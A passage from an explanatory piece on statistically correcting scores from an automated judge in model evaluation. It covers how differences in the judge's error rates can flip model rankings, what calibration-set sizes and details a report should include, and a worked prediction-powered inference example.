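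A harder test is to calculate how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between two models to reverse their ranking. Suppose both models have true scores near 80% and their judged scores are 3 points apart. If the judge's sensitivity is 4 points lower on one model than on the other, that difference alone can shift the gap by 3.2 points, enough to reverse the ranking. With a sensitivity around 90% and 100 correct answers labelled for each model, the difference in sensitivity has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the calibration set is too small to rule this out. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take more than 400 correct answers per model.

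### What to report

Readers need enough information to redo the correction or reject it, starting with the judge's exact version, instructions and settings, because error rates measured on one version may not hold for the next. Evaluators who keep the human-marked answers can recalibrate a new judge with little extra work by running it on the same answers.

A report should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with intervals. Fiedler adds that it should name the correction method and say whether the models shared a calibration set. The set's size and its numbers of correct and wrong answers also matter, since a set of 200 labels with only 10 wrong answers gives little information about specificity. If humans did not randomly choose which answers to mark, the report should explain how they chose them.

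The interval around each score should include uncertainty from both the judge's error rates and the choice of questions. Ranking two models requires an interval around the difference between their scores, calculated from the questions they share. When J is low or the error rates clearly differ, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable number.

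A complete statement for the earlier example of prediction-powered inference would fit in a few lines, including the judge's name and version. The model's estimated score is 52%, with a 95% interval from 46.5% to 57.5% that accounts for grader error. The judge accepted 60% of 10,000 answers. Humans marked another 200 randomly chosen answers. The judge accepted 96 of the 104 they marked correct and rejected 72 of the 96 they marked wrong.
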